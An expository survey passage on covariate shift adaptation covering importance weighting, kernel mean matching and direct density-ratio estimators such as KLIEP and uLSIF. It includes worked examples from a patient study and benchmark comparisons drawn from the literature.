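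For one common class of kernels, the best λ shrinks as B^(−1/3), and the squared error grows as (B/n)^(2/3). If B is 8, the best penalty is half what it would be without a shift, and the error is four times as large. An analyst who keeps the old penalty smooths too much, and the bias term in the error bound grows in proportion to B instead of B^(2/3). Ordinary cross-validation would have this problem because it tunes the penalty for the source. This supports part of Sugiyama's reply, that training without weights can work well but the analyst still has to account for the target when tuning.

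However, tuning does not require weights. Wang (2023) chooses the ridge penalty using pseudo-labels, which a preliminary model predicts for the target inputs. According to Ge and colleagues, this method has optimality guarantees when the density ratio is bounded, even if the analyst does not know the size of the shift. Sugiyama's claim that weights are indispensable is therefore too strong, at least for this kind of regression.

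A second result by Ma and colleagues shows that a correct model class is not enough either. One can minimise the training error among all functions with norm at most 1 instead of adding a penalty. Without a shift, this method is minimax optimal if the true function satisfies the limit. Under covariate shift, it can do much worse than the penalised fit. In the hardest cases, where B grows as n^(2/3), its worst-case error does not shrink as the sample grows, while the penalised fit's error falls as n^(−2/9). The well-tuned penalised fit often has a much larger norm than the true function, and the limit excludes such fits.

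A bounded density ratio is a strong assumption. It fails even when source and target are normal with the same mean and have variances of 0.9 and 1, respectively. For such cases, Ma and colleagues assume only that the mean squared weight under the source is at most some number V². They weight each example by its density ratio but cap the weights at √(nV²), which is 200 for 10,000 examples and V² = 4. For kernels whose basis functions are bounded, this fit is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their argument for the unweighted fit no longer applies in these cases, but they do not prove that the unweighted fit fails.

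Later papers extend this analysis to other methods. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) covers other loss functions, including those for classification and for estimating quantiles. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) covers a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression.

### Flexible models that are still wrong

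Most of these results assume that the model class contains the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, drop this assumption for kernel ridge regression. They show that Shimodaira's result carries over to this much larger class of models. The unweighted fit converges to the function in the class closest to the true one on the source distribution, and the weighted fit converges to the closest on the target distribution. If the class does not contain the true function, the unweighted fit can remain biased on the target however much data it is trained on.

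Their theorem applies only when a closest function exists. The functions available with a Gaussian kernel can approximate practically any other function as closely as one likes, so a closest one exists only if the class already contains the true function. The permanent bias arises in classes with a structural restriction, for example when a model adds up a smooth function of each input but the true relation includes an interaction between two inputs.

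Such restrictions are easy to build into an experiment. One test in *TILT* (2026) uses an outcome that follows a cubic curve plus a rapid local oscillation, chosen so that an unweighted linear model extrapolates poorly into the target region. The test shows that correcting for the shift can matter, but not how often it does in practice.

Even when weights are useful, they need not reflect every shift in x. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes learning a representation of x that keeps the information useful for predicting y, and computing the weights from that representation. The paper gives an example where ignoring a relevant shift causes bias and weighting for an irrelevant one increases the error.

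### Estimating an average over the target

Weights can also improve on a flexible model when the aim is to estimate an average over the target, such as a population's disease rate. *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm For Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2025) fits a model to one part of the data and averages its predictions over the target. It then weights the rest of the data to estimate the model's average error on the target, and adds that estimate as a correction. If the density ratio is known and the first-stage model is good enough, the estimator's error matches the minimax lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

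In the patient study, suppose the model wrongly predicts a rate of 0.28 for everyone. The weighted average of the outcomes is 0.40, so the correction is 0.12, which brings the final estimate to the correct 0.40. Now suppose the model has the correct rates, 0.2 and 0.6, but the analyst mistakenly gives every patient a weight of 1. The average prediction over the population is 0.40, and the errors within each age group average zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.40. The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either the model or the weights are right.

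## Kernel mean matching

*Kernel mean matching*, a method from Huang and colleagues, estimates the weights without estimating the densities p(x) and q(x). This avoids two problems with estimating each density separately and dividing q(x) by p(x). Densities are hard to estimate with more than a few input variables, and where p(x) is small, a small error in it becomes a large error in the weight. Kernel mean matching needs only the source inputs and a sample of unlabeled target inputs. It chooses the weights so that certain averages over the weighted source equal the same averages over the target.

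### Matching means in feature space

If x is a single number, such as a patient's age, we could weight the source data so that its average age equals the target's. Many sets of weights do this, and most leave other differences, such as in the spread of ages. Also matching the average of x² makes the variances equal, and adding the average of x³ removes some of the difference in asymmetry. The quantities whose averages we match are called *features*, and Φ(x) denotes the list of them. The average of Φ(x) over a distribution is that distribution's *feature mean*. The longer the list, the fewer distributions share a feature mean.

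Kernels make very long lists practical. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. An algorithm that uses the features only through inner products never has to write out the lists, which can even be infinite. The Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−σ‖x − x′‖²),

is 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so it works as a similarity score.

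With the Gaussian kernel, the feature mean determines the whole distribution. The average of any weighted sum of the features depends only on the feature mean. The Gaussian kernel is also *universal*, which means that these weighted sums can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. So if two distributions have the same feature mean, every continuous function has the same average under both, which is possible only if the distributions are the same.

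Non-negative weights w(x) that average 1 over the source turn p(x) into a new distribution, w(x)p(x). If its feature mean equals the target's, then w(x)p(x) = q(x), because feature means identify distributions. The density ratio q/p is therefore the only solution, and overlap ensures that it exists. Cortes and colleagues judged the original proof that feature means identify distributions incomplete and supplied a full one.

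In the patient study, let Φ be (1, 0) for a younger patient and (0, 1) for an older one. The weighted source mean is (0.8 × w_younger, 0.2 × w_older) and the target mean is (0.5, 0.5). They match only when w_younger = 0.625 and w_older = 2.5, the same weights as before. If the kernel did not distinguish younger from older patients, any weights averaging 1 over the source would match the means, including a weight of 1 for everyone.

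### The quadratic program

In practice we have n source inputs xᵢ and m target inputs x′ⱼ instead of the distributions. The method minimises the squared distance between the weighted source mean, (1/n) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ), and the target mean, (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ). Expanding the square leaves only inner products. After dropping a constant and rescaling, the problem is to minimise

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ κᵢ wᵢ, with κᵢ = (n/m) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ),

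subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and |Σ wᵢ − n| ≤ nε.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. κᵢ is large when many target inputs resemble xᵢ, which raises that example's weight. The double sum grows when similar source examples all have large weights, so minimizing it lowers the weights of examples in crowded regions. In the study, with 500 enrolled patients and a target sample that is half younger, κ is 250 for every patient. Dividing by the number of enrolled patients in each age group gives a weight of 250/400 = 0.625 for each younger patient and 250/100 = 2.5 for each older one.

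The cap B keeps a few examples from dominating but introduces some bias. With B = 2 and ε = 0, the older patients get a weight of 2 and the younger ones 0.75. The estimated disease rate is then 0.36, between the unweighted 0.28 and the true 0.40.

The tolerance ε is needed because even the true weights rarely average exactly 1 in a finite sample. The standard deviation of their average is at most B/(2√n), so Huang and colleagues recommend an ε of the order of B/√n. Their experiments used B = 1000 and ε = 1 − 1/√n, which for 400 examples lets the average weight lie anywhere from 0.05 to 1.95. Neither the bound B nor the tolerance can have restricted the weights much. In learners with a penalty, larger weights increase the loss relative to the penalty, so some of the reported improvements may come from a change in the effective penalty.

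### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove that, if the density ratio never exceeds B, the true weights bring the two feature means close together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

R (1 + √(2 log(2/δ))) √(B²/n + 1/m),

where R is the greatest length of a feature list (1 for the Gaussian kernel). Doubling B calls for four times as many source examples.

If the true weights satisfy the program's constraints, the program's solution has a gap no larger than theirs. But quite different weights can have an equally small gap, and Huang and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee weights close to the true ones. If two source patients are almost identical, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the feature mean, so the data do not determine how to divide the weight between them.

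Cortes and colleagues bound the error in the weights. With ε = 0, their bound is proportional to the gap divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of source examples. This eigenvalue is near zero when some examples are nearly interchangeable. For two examples with similarity 0.99, the eigenvalue is 0.01, which makes the bound ten times as large as for two examples with similarity 0. Larger samples contain closer pairs, so the bound can grow even as the gap shrinks.

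For a kernel model trained with a penalty, the difference in target risk between using the estimated weights and using the true ones is at most proportional to √(B²/n + 1/m) times the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, divided by the penalty. A heavier penalty therefore makes the model less sensitive to errors in the weights.

However, inaccurate weights can still produce accurate averages. Shifting weight between two nearly identical patients barely changes the feature mean or the average of any function that varies smoothly with x. For a function f in the kernel's space, the weighted source average and the target average differ by at most ‖f‖ times the gap between the weighted source and target feature means. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) builds on this bound to study how well the method estimates the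 average outcome in the target. The same analysis applies to the target risk of a fixed predictor if the predictor's loss replaces the outcome.

How fast the error shrinks depends on the regression function, the expected outcome at each x. If this function lies in the kernel's space, the error shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to √(B²/n + 1/m). Yu and Szepesvári call this assumption nearly impossible. For functions outside the space, the rate depends on how well functions inside it can approximate them, which a parameter θ measures. The error then shrinks as n^(−θ/(2(θ+2))) if the target sample grows along with the source. At θ = 2 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. With a Gaussian kernel and a regression function that isn't smooth, their bound shrinks only as a power of log n. If that power is 1, going from a thousand examples to a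 million roughly halves the bound.

Yu and Szepesvári also compare the method with a *plug-in* estimate, which fits a regression to the source and averages its predictions over the target. Their bound for the plug-in estimate improves no faster than n^(−1/4), even for the smoothest functions, and they conclude that matching is superior. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) repeats that conclusion. But comparing two upper bounds cannot show which method is better, because the looser bound may reflect a weaker proof. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) show that when the regression function is in the kernel's space, a plug-in estimate from a different kind of kernel regression needs about as many examples as the standard analysis requires for matching. They regard matching's good performance in practice as still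 unexplained.

### Experiments

On Shimodaira's polynomial example, Huang and colleagues report a lower average error over 100 trials for kernel mean matching than for the true density ratio or for weights chosen by the information criterion. Estimated weights can do better than the true ones because matching also corrects for chance imbalances in the sample. If the patient study happened to enrol 90 older patients instead of 100 among its 500, they would count as 225 under the true weight of 2.5. Matching would raise their weight to 2.78, so they would count as the correct 250.

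Their main test was a set of 23 experiments on public data sets, with deliberately biased selection of training examples. They compared kernel mean matching with unweighted training and with weights from the true selection probabilities. It was the most accurate method in 13 experiments and beat unweighted training in all 23. The table gives some of the results. Classification results are error rates. Regression results are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the outcome, so always predicting the average test outcome would score about 1.

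| Data | Selection depends on | Unweighted | True selection probabilities | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (regression) | outcome | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| California housing (regression) | outcome | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Ailerons (regression) | outcome | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| CPU activity (regression) | inputs | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Boston housing (regression) | inputs | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
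| Breast cancer (classification) | inputs | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| German credit (classification) | inputs | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |

Some of these improvements are tiny, and the one on the credit data is smaller than the reported spread of 0.004. The largest are over very poor models. In six of the twelve regression experiments, the error with kernel mean matching was still above 1, so predicting the average test outcome every time would have done better. The researchers used the same kernel width for matching and learning, and described their kernels as somewhat large, which makes the fitted functions smooth. They found no improvement on the smaller data sets, where weighting leaves too few effective examples.

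Cortes and colleagues got less favourable results on nine regression data sets, including several from the earlier experiments. They had code and advice from Arthur Gretton, one of the method's inventors. Selection depended on the inputs, and for each data set they tried ten random directions of bias and kept the one where the true weights helped most. Besides kernel mean matching, they tested a simpler method that estimates selection probabilities by counting within each leaf of a regression tree.

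| Data | Unweighted | True selection probabilities | Tree leaves | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| CPU activity | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.518 |
| Boston housing | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.469 |
| Puma8nh (simulated robot arm) | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

Kernel mean matching did worse than unweighted training on four of the nine datasets, including abalone and California housing, where Huang and colleagues had found clear gains. The tree method beat unweighted training on all nine and beat kernel mean matching on seven. The two papers differ in the selection, the learner and the kernel width, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. But the unweighted models of Cortes and colleagues were much better, with an error on California housing of 0.395, against 2.29 in the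 earlier paper.

The chapter by the inventors of kernel mean matching in the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues supports this. When the models were well tuned, the method often changed nothing or did slight harm, which is consistent with Gretton's comment at the end of the book. The 13 wins out of 23 are therefore a poor guide to what to expect from the method with a carefully tuned model.

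### Selection on the label

In seven of the 23 experiments, and in some separate tests, selection depended on the outcome alone. The covariate shift assumption then fails and weights based on x are in general wrong, but the method still improved on unweighted training. In one of the separate tests, which used breast cancer data, Huang and colleagues selected benign examples with probability 0.1 and malignant ones with probability 0.9, which cut the benign share from about 67% to 18%. Kernel mean matching reduced the error, and with larger training sets it had lower error than weighting by the true selection probabilities. It gave the benign examples high weights and the malignant ones low weights without using any labels.

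A likely explanation, which the paper does not test, is that x nearly determines y in these data. Under label shift, the density ratio at x is an average of the label weights,

q(x)/p(x) = Σ w(y) p(y|x),

where the sum runs over the labels y. Here the correct label weights are 3.67 for benign and 0.41 for malignant. Where 99% of the source examples are benign, the density ratio is 3.63, almost exactly the benign weight. Where the classes are evenly mixed, every example gets 2.04, which is too little for the benign ones and five times too much for the malignant ones. Classifiers make few errors on these data, so few examples can lie in such mixed regions.

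Age is a much weaker predictor of disease in the patient example. The class-balanced sample from the first section contains 400 ill and 400 healthy patients. Matching on age lowers the estimated disease rate only from 0.50 to 0.48, while the true rate is 0.40.

Another test used 102 samples of prostate tissue, with the activity of 12,600 genes measured in each. The selection probabilities were 0.85 for normal tissue and 0.15 for tumours. Over 500 repetitions, kernel mean matching was much more accurate than unweighted training and came very close to the true weights. Gene activity may well separate tumours from normal tissue almost completely, so the same explanation could apply. That explanation fits the regression results less well. Even with ideal weights, the abalone model of Cortes and colleagues had an error equal to 55% of the variance in the outcome, so the inputs are far from determining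 the outcome. The poor unweighted baseline may explain more of the improvement there.

### Choosing the kernel

An extreme kernel width makes the method useless. If the kernel is so wide that all inputs score as similar, almost any weights averaging 1 will match the means. If it is so narrow that each input resembles only itself, every κᵢ is close to zero and the program gives all examples nearly equal weight. Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a width between these extremes, but Cortes and colleagues know of no principled way to apply it here. The method produces weights only for the source examples it is given, not a function that could assign weights to held-out ones. Methods that estimate the density ratio as a function avoid this problem. Yu and Szepesvári advise choosing a kernel under which the regression function has a small norm, which requires knowing something about that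 function in advance.

### Cost and recent extensions

Memory also limits kernel mean matching, because the kernel matrix has n² entries for n source examples. With 10,000 examples, it has 100 million entries and takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) studies random projections, which replace the full kernel matrix with a smaller approximation, for the related problem of fitting a kernel regression. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* uses neither a kernel nor optimisation. Each target input adds an equal share of weight to the nearest source example. With 500 source examples and 1,000 target inputs, a source example that is nearest to three target inputs gets a weight of 500 × 3/1,000 = 1.5.

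Two papers from 2026 extend kernel mean matching. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) apply it to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They bound the difference between the actual and chosen probabilities by the sum of three terms. The first grows with the gap between the feature means, the second is proportional to 1/√(effective sample size), and the third measures how well the kernel can represent the scores that determine the sets. Forcing a match in regions with few source examples reduces the first term but requires large weights, which increase the second.

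The solution is to let the program drop target inputs as well. Each target input gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the user sets the minimum share to keep. The method discards the inputs with low weights and then runs ordinary kernel mean matching on the rest. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the gap between nominal and actual coverage was less than half that of existing approaches. The guarantee applies only to the inputs that remain, and it is loose. With an effective sample size of 1,000 and 95% confidence, the second term alone allows an error of about 20 percentage points.

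The other extension concerns data that are not independent, such as hourly readings from one sensor. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) replaces the number of examples in the error bound with a smaller number that accounts for the correlation between them. This correction is separate from the loss of effective sample size through unequal weights. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring readings and falls by a tenth with each further step, 1,900 readings are worth about 100 independent ones. Confidence intervals based on the corrected number came close to their nominal coverage on synthetic data. On three real monitoring data sets they fell short of it, but by much less than intervals that assume independence. The theory requires the outcomes to be independent given the inputs, and Zaytsev et al. acknowledge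 that unrecorded factors shared by nearby locations can violate this.

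## Estimating the density ratio directly

Kernel mean matching computes one weight per source example. Several other methods instead fit the density ratio as a function of x, which makes cross-validation possible. Neither approach estimates p(x) and q(x) separately.

### The trouble with dividing two densities

Division can greatly magnify an error in p(x). If the target density at some x is 0.1 and the source density is 0.01, the weight is 10. Underestimating the source density by 0.005 doubles the weight to 20. Where the source density is 0.5, the same error changes the weight by only 1%. Errors therefore matter most where the source density is low, which is also where there are the fewest source examples.

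Dividing two density estimates becomes less accurate as the number of inputs grows. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 source examples from a standard normal distribution with up to 20 inputs, and 1,000 target examples from the same distribution with the mean of the first input changed from 0 to 1. Over 100 repetitions, the error from dividing the estimates rose sharply with the number of inputs. Direct methods did better if their kernel width suited the data. The true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½), which depends only on the first input. With 20 inputs, each density estimate has to describe all of them, although 19 cancel in the ratio.

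### Turning a classifier into a ratio

One direct method pools the two samples, labels each example "source" or "target", and trains a classifier to predict that label from x. With n_p source and n_q target examples, Bayes' rule gives

P(target|x) = n_q q(x) / (n_q q(x) + n_p p(x)).

Dividing this by P(source|x) gives the odds, which equal (n_q/n_p) · q(x)/p(x). Hence

w(x) = (n_p/n_q) · P(target|x) / P(source|x).

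*A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) writes the correction for sample sizes as (1 − π)/π, where π is the share of target examples in the pool.

In the patient study, we can pool the 500 enrolled patients with 500 people drawn from the population, half of whom are younger. The pool contains 400 + 250 = 650 younger people, so a younger person has a probability of 250/650 = 0.385 of being labeled "target". The odds are 250/400 = 0.625, which is the correct weight. For older people, the probability is 250/350 = 0.714 and the odds are 2.5. Drawing 1,000 people from the population instead of 500 would double all the odds, and multiplying them by 500/1,000 corrects for that.

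*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) cites papers from 1998 onwards that use classifiers in this way, including a 2009 paper in which Bickel and colleagues used logistic regression. Plain logistic regression assumes that log w is a linear function of x, which is exactly true if the source and target are normal with the same covariance.

The classifier has to output accurate probabilities, especially near 1. When the two samples are the same size, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.995 gives 199.

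### KLIEP

The *Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure*, or KLIEP, is the method that Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues proposed. If r(x) is a candidate for the ratio, then r(x)p(x) is a candidate for the target density. KLIEP picks the r for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to rp is smallest:

∫ q log(q / (r p)) = ∫ q log(q/p) − ∫ q log r.

The first term on the right does not depend on r, so it is enough to maximise the average of log r over the target examples. Doubling r always increases this average, so the method needs a constraint. Because rp must integrate to 1, r has to average 1 over the source examples.

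For the two age groups, this means maximising 0.5 log r_younger + 0.5 log r_older subject to 0.8 r_younger + 0.2 r_older = 1. At the maximum, each group's term in the constraint equals its share of the target, so 0.8 r_younger = 0.5 and 0.2 r_older = 0.5. This again gives r_younger = 0.625 and r_older = 2.5.

For continuous inputs, r is a sum of Gaussian bumps with non-negative coefficients, centred on up to 100 randomly chosen target examples, where the ratio tends to be large and more detail is needed. The fitting problem has a single optimum. The kernel width is chosen by fitting r without part of the target sample and keeping the width that gives the highest average log r on the held-out part. This uses up no labelled data, because the held-out examples are unlabelled target inputs, which are often plentiful.

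Sugiyama and colleagues then tested the weights on nine benchmark data sets with 100 source and 500 target examples, repeating each test 100 times. The table gives the prediction error relative to an unweighted fit. The kernel mean matching column uses the width with the best average among the three reported.

| Data | KLIEP | Two density estimates | Kernel mean matching | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
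| kin-8fm (simulated robot arm) | 0.86 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| Abalone | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Ringnorm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average of all nine | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.06 |

KLIEP was the only one of these methods that beat the unweighted fit on all nine data sets, although the average gain was just 6%. Dividing two density estimates did worse than the unweighted fit on seven of them. Logistic regression did worse on the four robot-arm data sets and better on the other five. The logistic regression used Gaussian kernels as features, so these results do not show how the plain linear version would have done.

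Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, prove that KLIEP converges. Its error shrinks as 1/√n with a fixed set of basis functions, and slightly more slowly when the basis functions are centred on the target examples. The proofs assume that the ratio lies between two positive constants. Two normal distributions with different means and equal variances violate this assumption, since their ratio approaches zero in one direction and infinity in the other.

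### Least squares

*Least-squares importance fitting*, or LSIF, minimises the squared difference between r and the true ratio w, averaged over the source. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

½ E_p[(r − w)²] = ½ E_p[r²] − E_p[r w] + constant = ½ E_p[r²] − E_q[r] + constant.

The last step uses the reweighting identity. Both remaining averages can come from samples, one from the source and one from the target.

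Let r(x) = Σ θⱼ Kⱼ(x), where the Kⱼ are again Gaussian bumps. Let H be the matrix of source averages of KⱼKₖ, and h the list of target averages of Kⱼ. LSIF requires the coefficients θⱼ to be non-negative, which makes it a quadratic program. The *unconstrained* version, uLSIF, drops that requirement and adds a penalty ½λ Σ θⱼ². Its solution is a formula:

θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h.

Fitting the model only requires solving a system of linear equations, and cross-validation on the same squared-error criterion can choose both λ and the kernel width. The solution can contain negative coefficients, so *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026), which uses uLSIF to compare normal and suspect data, sets them to zero afterwards.

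With one indicator per age group, H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and h is (0.5, 0.5). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The penalty shrinks the larger weight more, so an older patient counts three times as much as a younger one instead of four times.

### One family of losses

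Logistic regression, KLIEP and least squares all minimise a *Bregman divergence* between the true ratio and the estimate. Take a convex function φ and draw its tangent at r. The divergence is the gap between φ and that tangent at w, averaged over the source:

E_p[φ(w) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(w − r)].

It is zero only if r equals w. The unknown w multiplies φ′(r) in just one term, and the reweighting identity turns that term into a target average. Apart from a constant, the divergence is therefore

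E_p[φ′(r) r − φ(r)] − E_q[φ′(r)],

and *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates it by replacing both expectations with sample averages. Each choice of φ gives a different method.

| Method | φ(t) | What it minimises | φ″(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1+t) log(1+t) | E_p[log(1+r)] − E_q[log(r/(1+r))] | 1/(t(1+t)) |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[r] − E_q[log r] | 1/t |
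| LSIF and uLSIF | (t−1)²/2 | ½ E_p[r²] − E_q[r] | 1 |

For KLIEP, the constraint fixes E_p[r] at 1, which leaves only the logarithm.

The last column shows how heavily each method penalises errors where the ratio is large. A small error e at a point where the true ratio is t adds about ½φ″(t)e² to the divergence. An error at a ratio of 10 therefore adds as much as the same error at a ratio of 1 under least squares, a tenth as much under KLIEP and 1/55 as much under logistic regression. This comparison uses absolute errors, which are more relevant here than percentage errors because the bias in a weighted average depends on the absolute error in the weights. A 10% error adds more at a ratio of 10 than at a ratio of 1 under all three methods.

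Zellinger reverses the procedure by choosing φ″ first and then deriving the loss. One choice, φ″(t) = exp(2t), penalizes errors at large ratios heavily. In a small regression example, weights from this loss gave a squared error on the target below 0.040, compared with more than 0.067 for weights from logistic regression. The error on the source was slightly higher.

Zellinger also used the weights to choose or combine neural networks in 484 tasks with product reviews, motion sensors and images. The new loss was among the best methods in 56% of comparisons, against 23% for least squares and 13% for logistic regression, but the differences in accuracy were mostly tiny. On the reviews, picking a single network gave an average accuracy of 77.6% with the new loss and 77.3% with logistic regression. Combining several networks gave 78.9% and 77.4%.

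### The relative ratio

All these methods have difficulty when the ratio has no upper limit. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, replace the source in the denominator with a mixture of source and target:

w_α(x) = q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)), with 0 ≤ α < 1.

When α is above zero, this *relative ratio* cannot exceed 1/α, because the denominator is always at least αq(x). It is also smoother than the ordinary ratio. The fit uses the uLSIF formula with H now averaged over the mixture, and α = 0 gives uLSIF. In one of their examples, the target is a standard normal distribution and the source has the same spread but a mean of 0.5. The ordinary ratio is unbounded, while the relative ratio with α = 0.5 stays below 2.

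As importance weights, however, relative ratios do not fully correct the shift. With α = 0.5, a younger patient gets a weight of 0.77 and an older one 1.43. After dividing by the total weight, the estimated disease rate is 0.33, between the unweighted 0.28 and the true 0.40. With α = 0.1 it is 0.38. In general, weighting the source by w_α gives a distribution proportional to

1 / (α/p(x) + (1 − α)/q(x)),

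a weighted harmonic mean of source and target. Shimodaira's w^λ leads to a geometric mean instead, and does not limit the weights. More data improves the estimate of w_α but does not remove the bias that comes from α. For detecting outliers or testing whether two samples differ, which Yamada and colleagues mainly had in mind, this bias matters less.

### Samples that barely overlap

A classifier can separate source from target perfectly and still give useless weights. Suppose both are normal with standard deviation 1, and the means are 0 for the source and 6 for the target. The true log ratio is 6x − 18. In samples of 100, the largest source value is typically about 2.5 and the smallest target value about 3.5, so a threshold at 3 makes no errors. Logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by making the curve steeper. The data no longer determine the slope, which depends instead on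 the penalty or on when training stops.

Intermediate distributions can help, because the ratio factors into a chain:

q/p = (q/m₂) · (m₂/m₁) · (m₁/p).

In the example, let m₁ and m₂ be normal with means 2 and 4. The three log ratios, from source to target, are 2x − 2, 2x − 6 and 2x − 10, which add up to 6x − 18. The means of neighbouring distributions are only two standard deviations apart. About 16% of each distribution lies on the wrong side of the midpoint, which is enough overlap for a classifier to estimate each slope.

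Rhodes and colleagues create such bridges by taking weighted averages of source and target points, as Kimura and Bondell (2024) describe in *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds*. The target's weight changes from one bridge to the next. The averaging puts points into the gap between source and target, which a mixture of unaltered points would leave empty. Choi and colleagues extended this method to a continuum of bridges.

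Kimura and Bondell consider a wider family of paths between the two distributions. They represent the intermediate distributions, or bridges, by reweighting existing points with the current estimate of the ratio, then re-estimate the ratio and repeat. They report better results than earlier methods with linear mixtures. In one test, however, going from 10 to 100 bridges only reduced the mean absolute error from 35.4 to 34.1, with a standard deviation of more than 2 between runs. Reweighting also cannot create points where the source has none.

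Using a chain to weight source examples requires extrapolation. In the example, the last classifier learns from points around 4 and 6, but the weights depend on its output at source points around 0. The result therefore depends on the log ratio still being linear that far away. Even the exact ratio would put most of the weight on a few source examples.

### Theory for unbounded ratios

Xu, Yu and Huang (*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, 2025) study neural networks that fit the ratio by least squares or a logistic loss. They allow the ratio to be unbounded, but it can grow no faster than a power of x. They also assume that the probability of the ratio exceeding t falls at least exponentially in t, and that the same holds for the size of the inputs. These assumptions hold for an exponential source and a gamma-distributed target with ratio w(x) = x, but not for two normal distributions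 with different means.

For a ratio with smoothness β and d inputs, the mean squared error of the least-squares estimate is at most of order n^(−2β/(d+2β)), up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the best possible rate. With β = 2, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples for one input and 11 times as many for ten. The logistic loss achieves the same rate, with larger logarithmic factors, if we also assume that weights very close to zero are rare.

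Their simulations used gamma distributions. With one input, the mean squared error on the source fell from 0.099 with 200 examples to 0.013 with 3,000. With five inputs, it fell from 4.03 to 1.35. Setting every weight to 1 would give an error of 5 with five inputs, so the estimate from 200 examples was hardly better than using no estimate.

Xu and colleagues then fitted neural networks to a regression problem with the same five inputs. They estimated the ratio from 500 unlabelled target inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on the target over 100 repetitions.

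| Noise (standard deviation) | Labelled source examples | No weights | True ratio | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 3.69 |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The unweighted fit outperformed the weighted fits in every setting, even when the weights used the true ratio. This agrees with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that, under the exponential-tail assumption, the unweighted fit's error on the target is at most its error on the source times a factor of order log n, plus a small remainder. Neither result covers a restricted model such as a straight line, whose error on the source never goes to zero.

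*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, from March 2026, relaxes the condition on the tails. Its method estimates the relative ratio with a kernel, caps the estimate just below 1/α, and converts it back:

w = (1 − α) w_α / (1 − α w_α).

Estimating the relative ratio first is necessary because the functions in the kernel's space are bounded, so they can represent the relative ratio but not an unbounded w. This approach is closely related to the classifier method, because if a share α of the pooled examples comes from the target, αw_α(x) is the probability that an example at x comes from the target. Converting w_α to w therefore uses the same odds formula, which is just as sensitive to errors when w_α is near its upper limit. With α = 0.5, relative ratios of 1.98 and 1.99 correspond to weights of 99 and 199. The cap keeps such errors from producing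 arbitrarily large weights.

The theory assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region, that the relative ratio belongs to the kernel's space, and that the source average of w^m is finite for some m above 2. If ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio, starting at ½, the root-mean-square error of the weights is at most of order

n^(−(1 − 4/m) · ι/(2ι+1)).

The bound therefore shrinks only if m is above 4, although the assumption allows smaller values. With ι = 1, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/6) for m = 8, and its rate approaches n^(−1/3) if all moments are finite.

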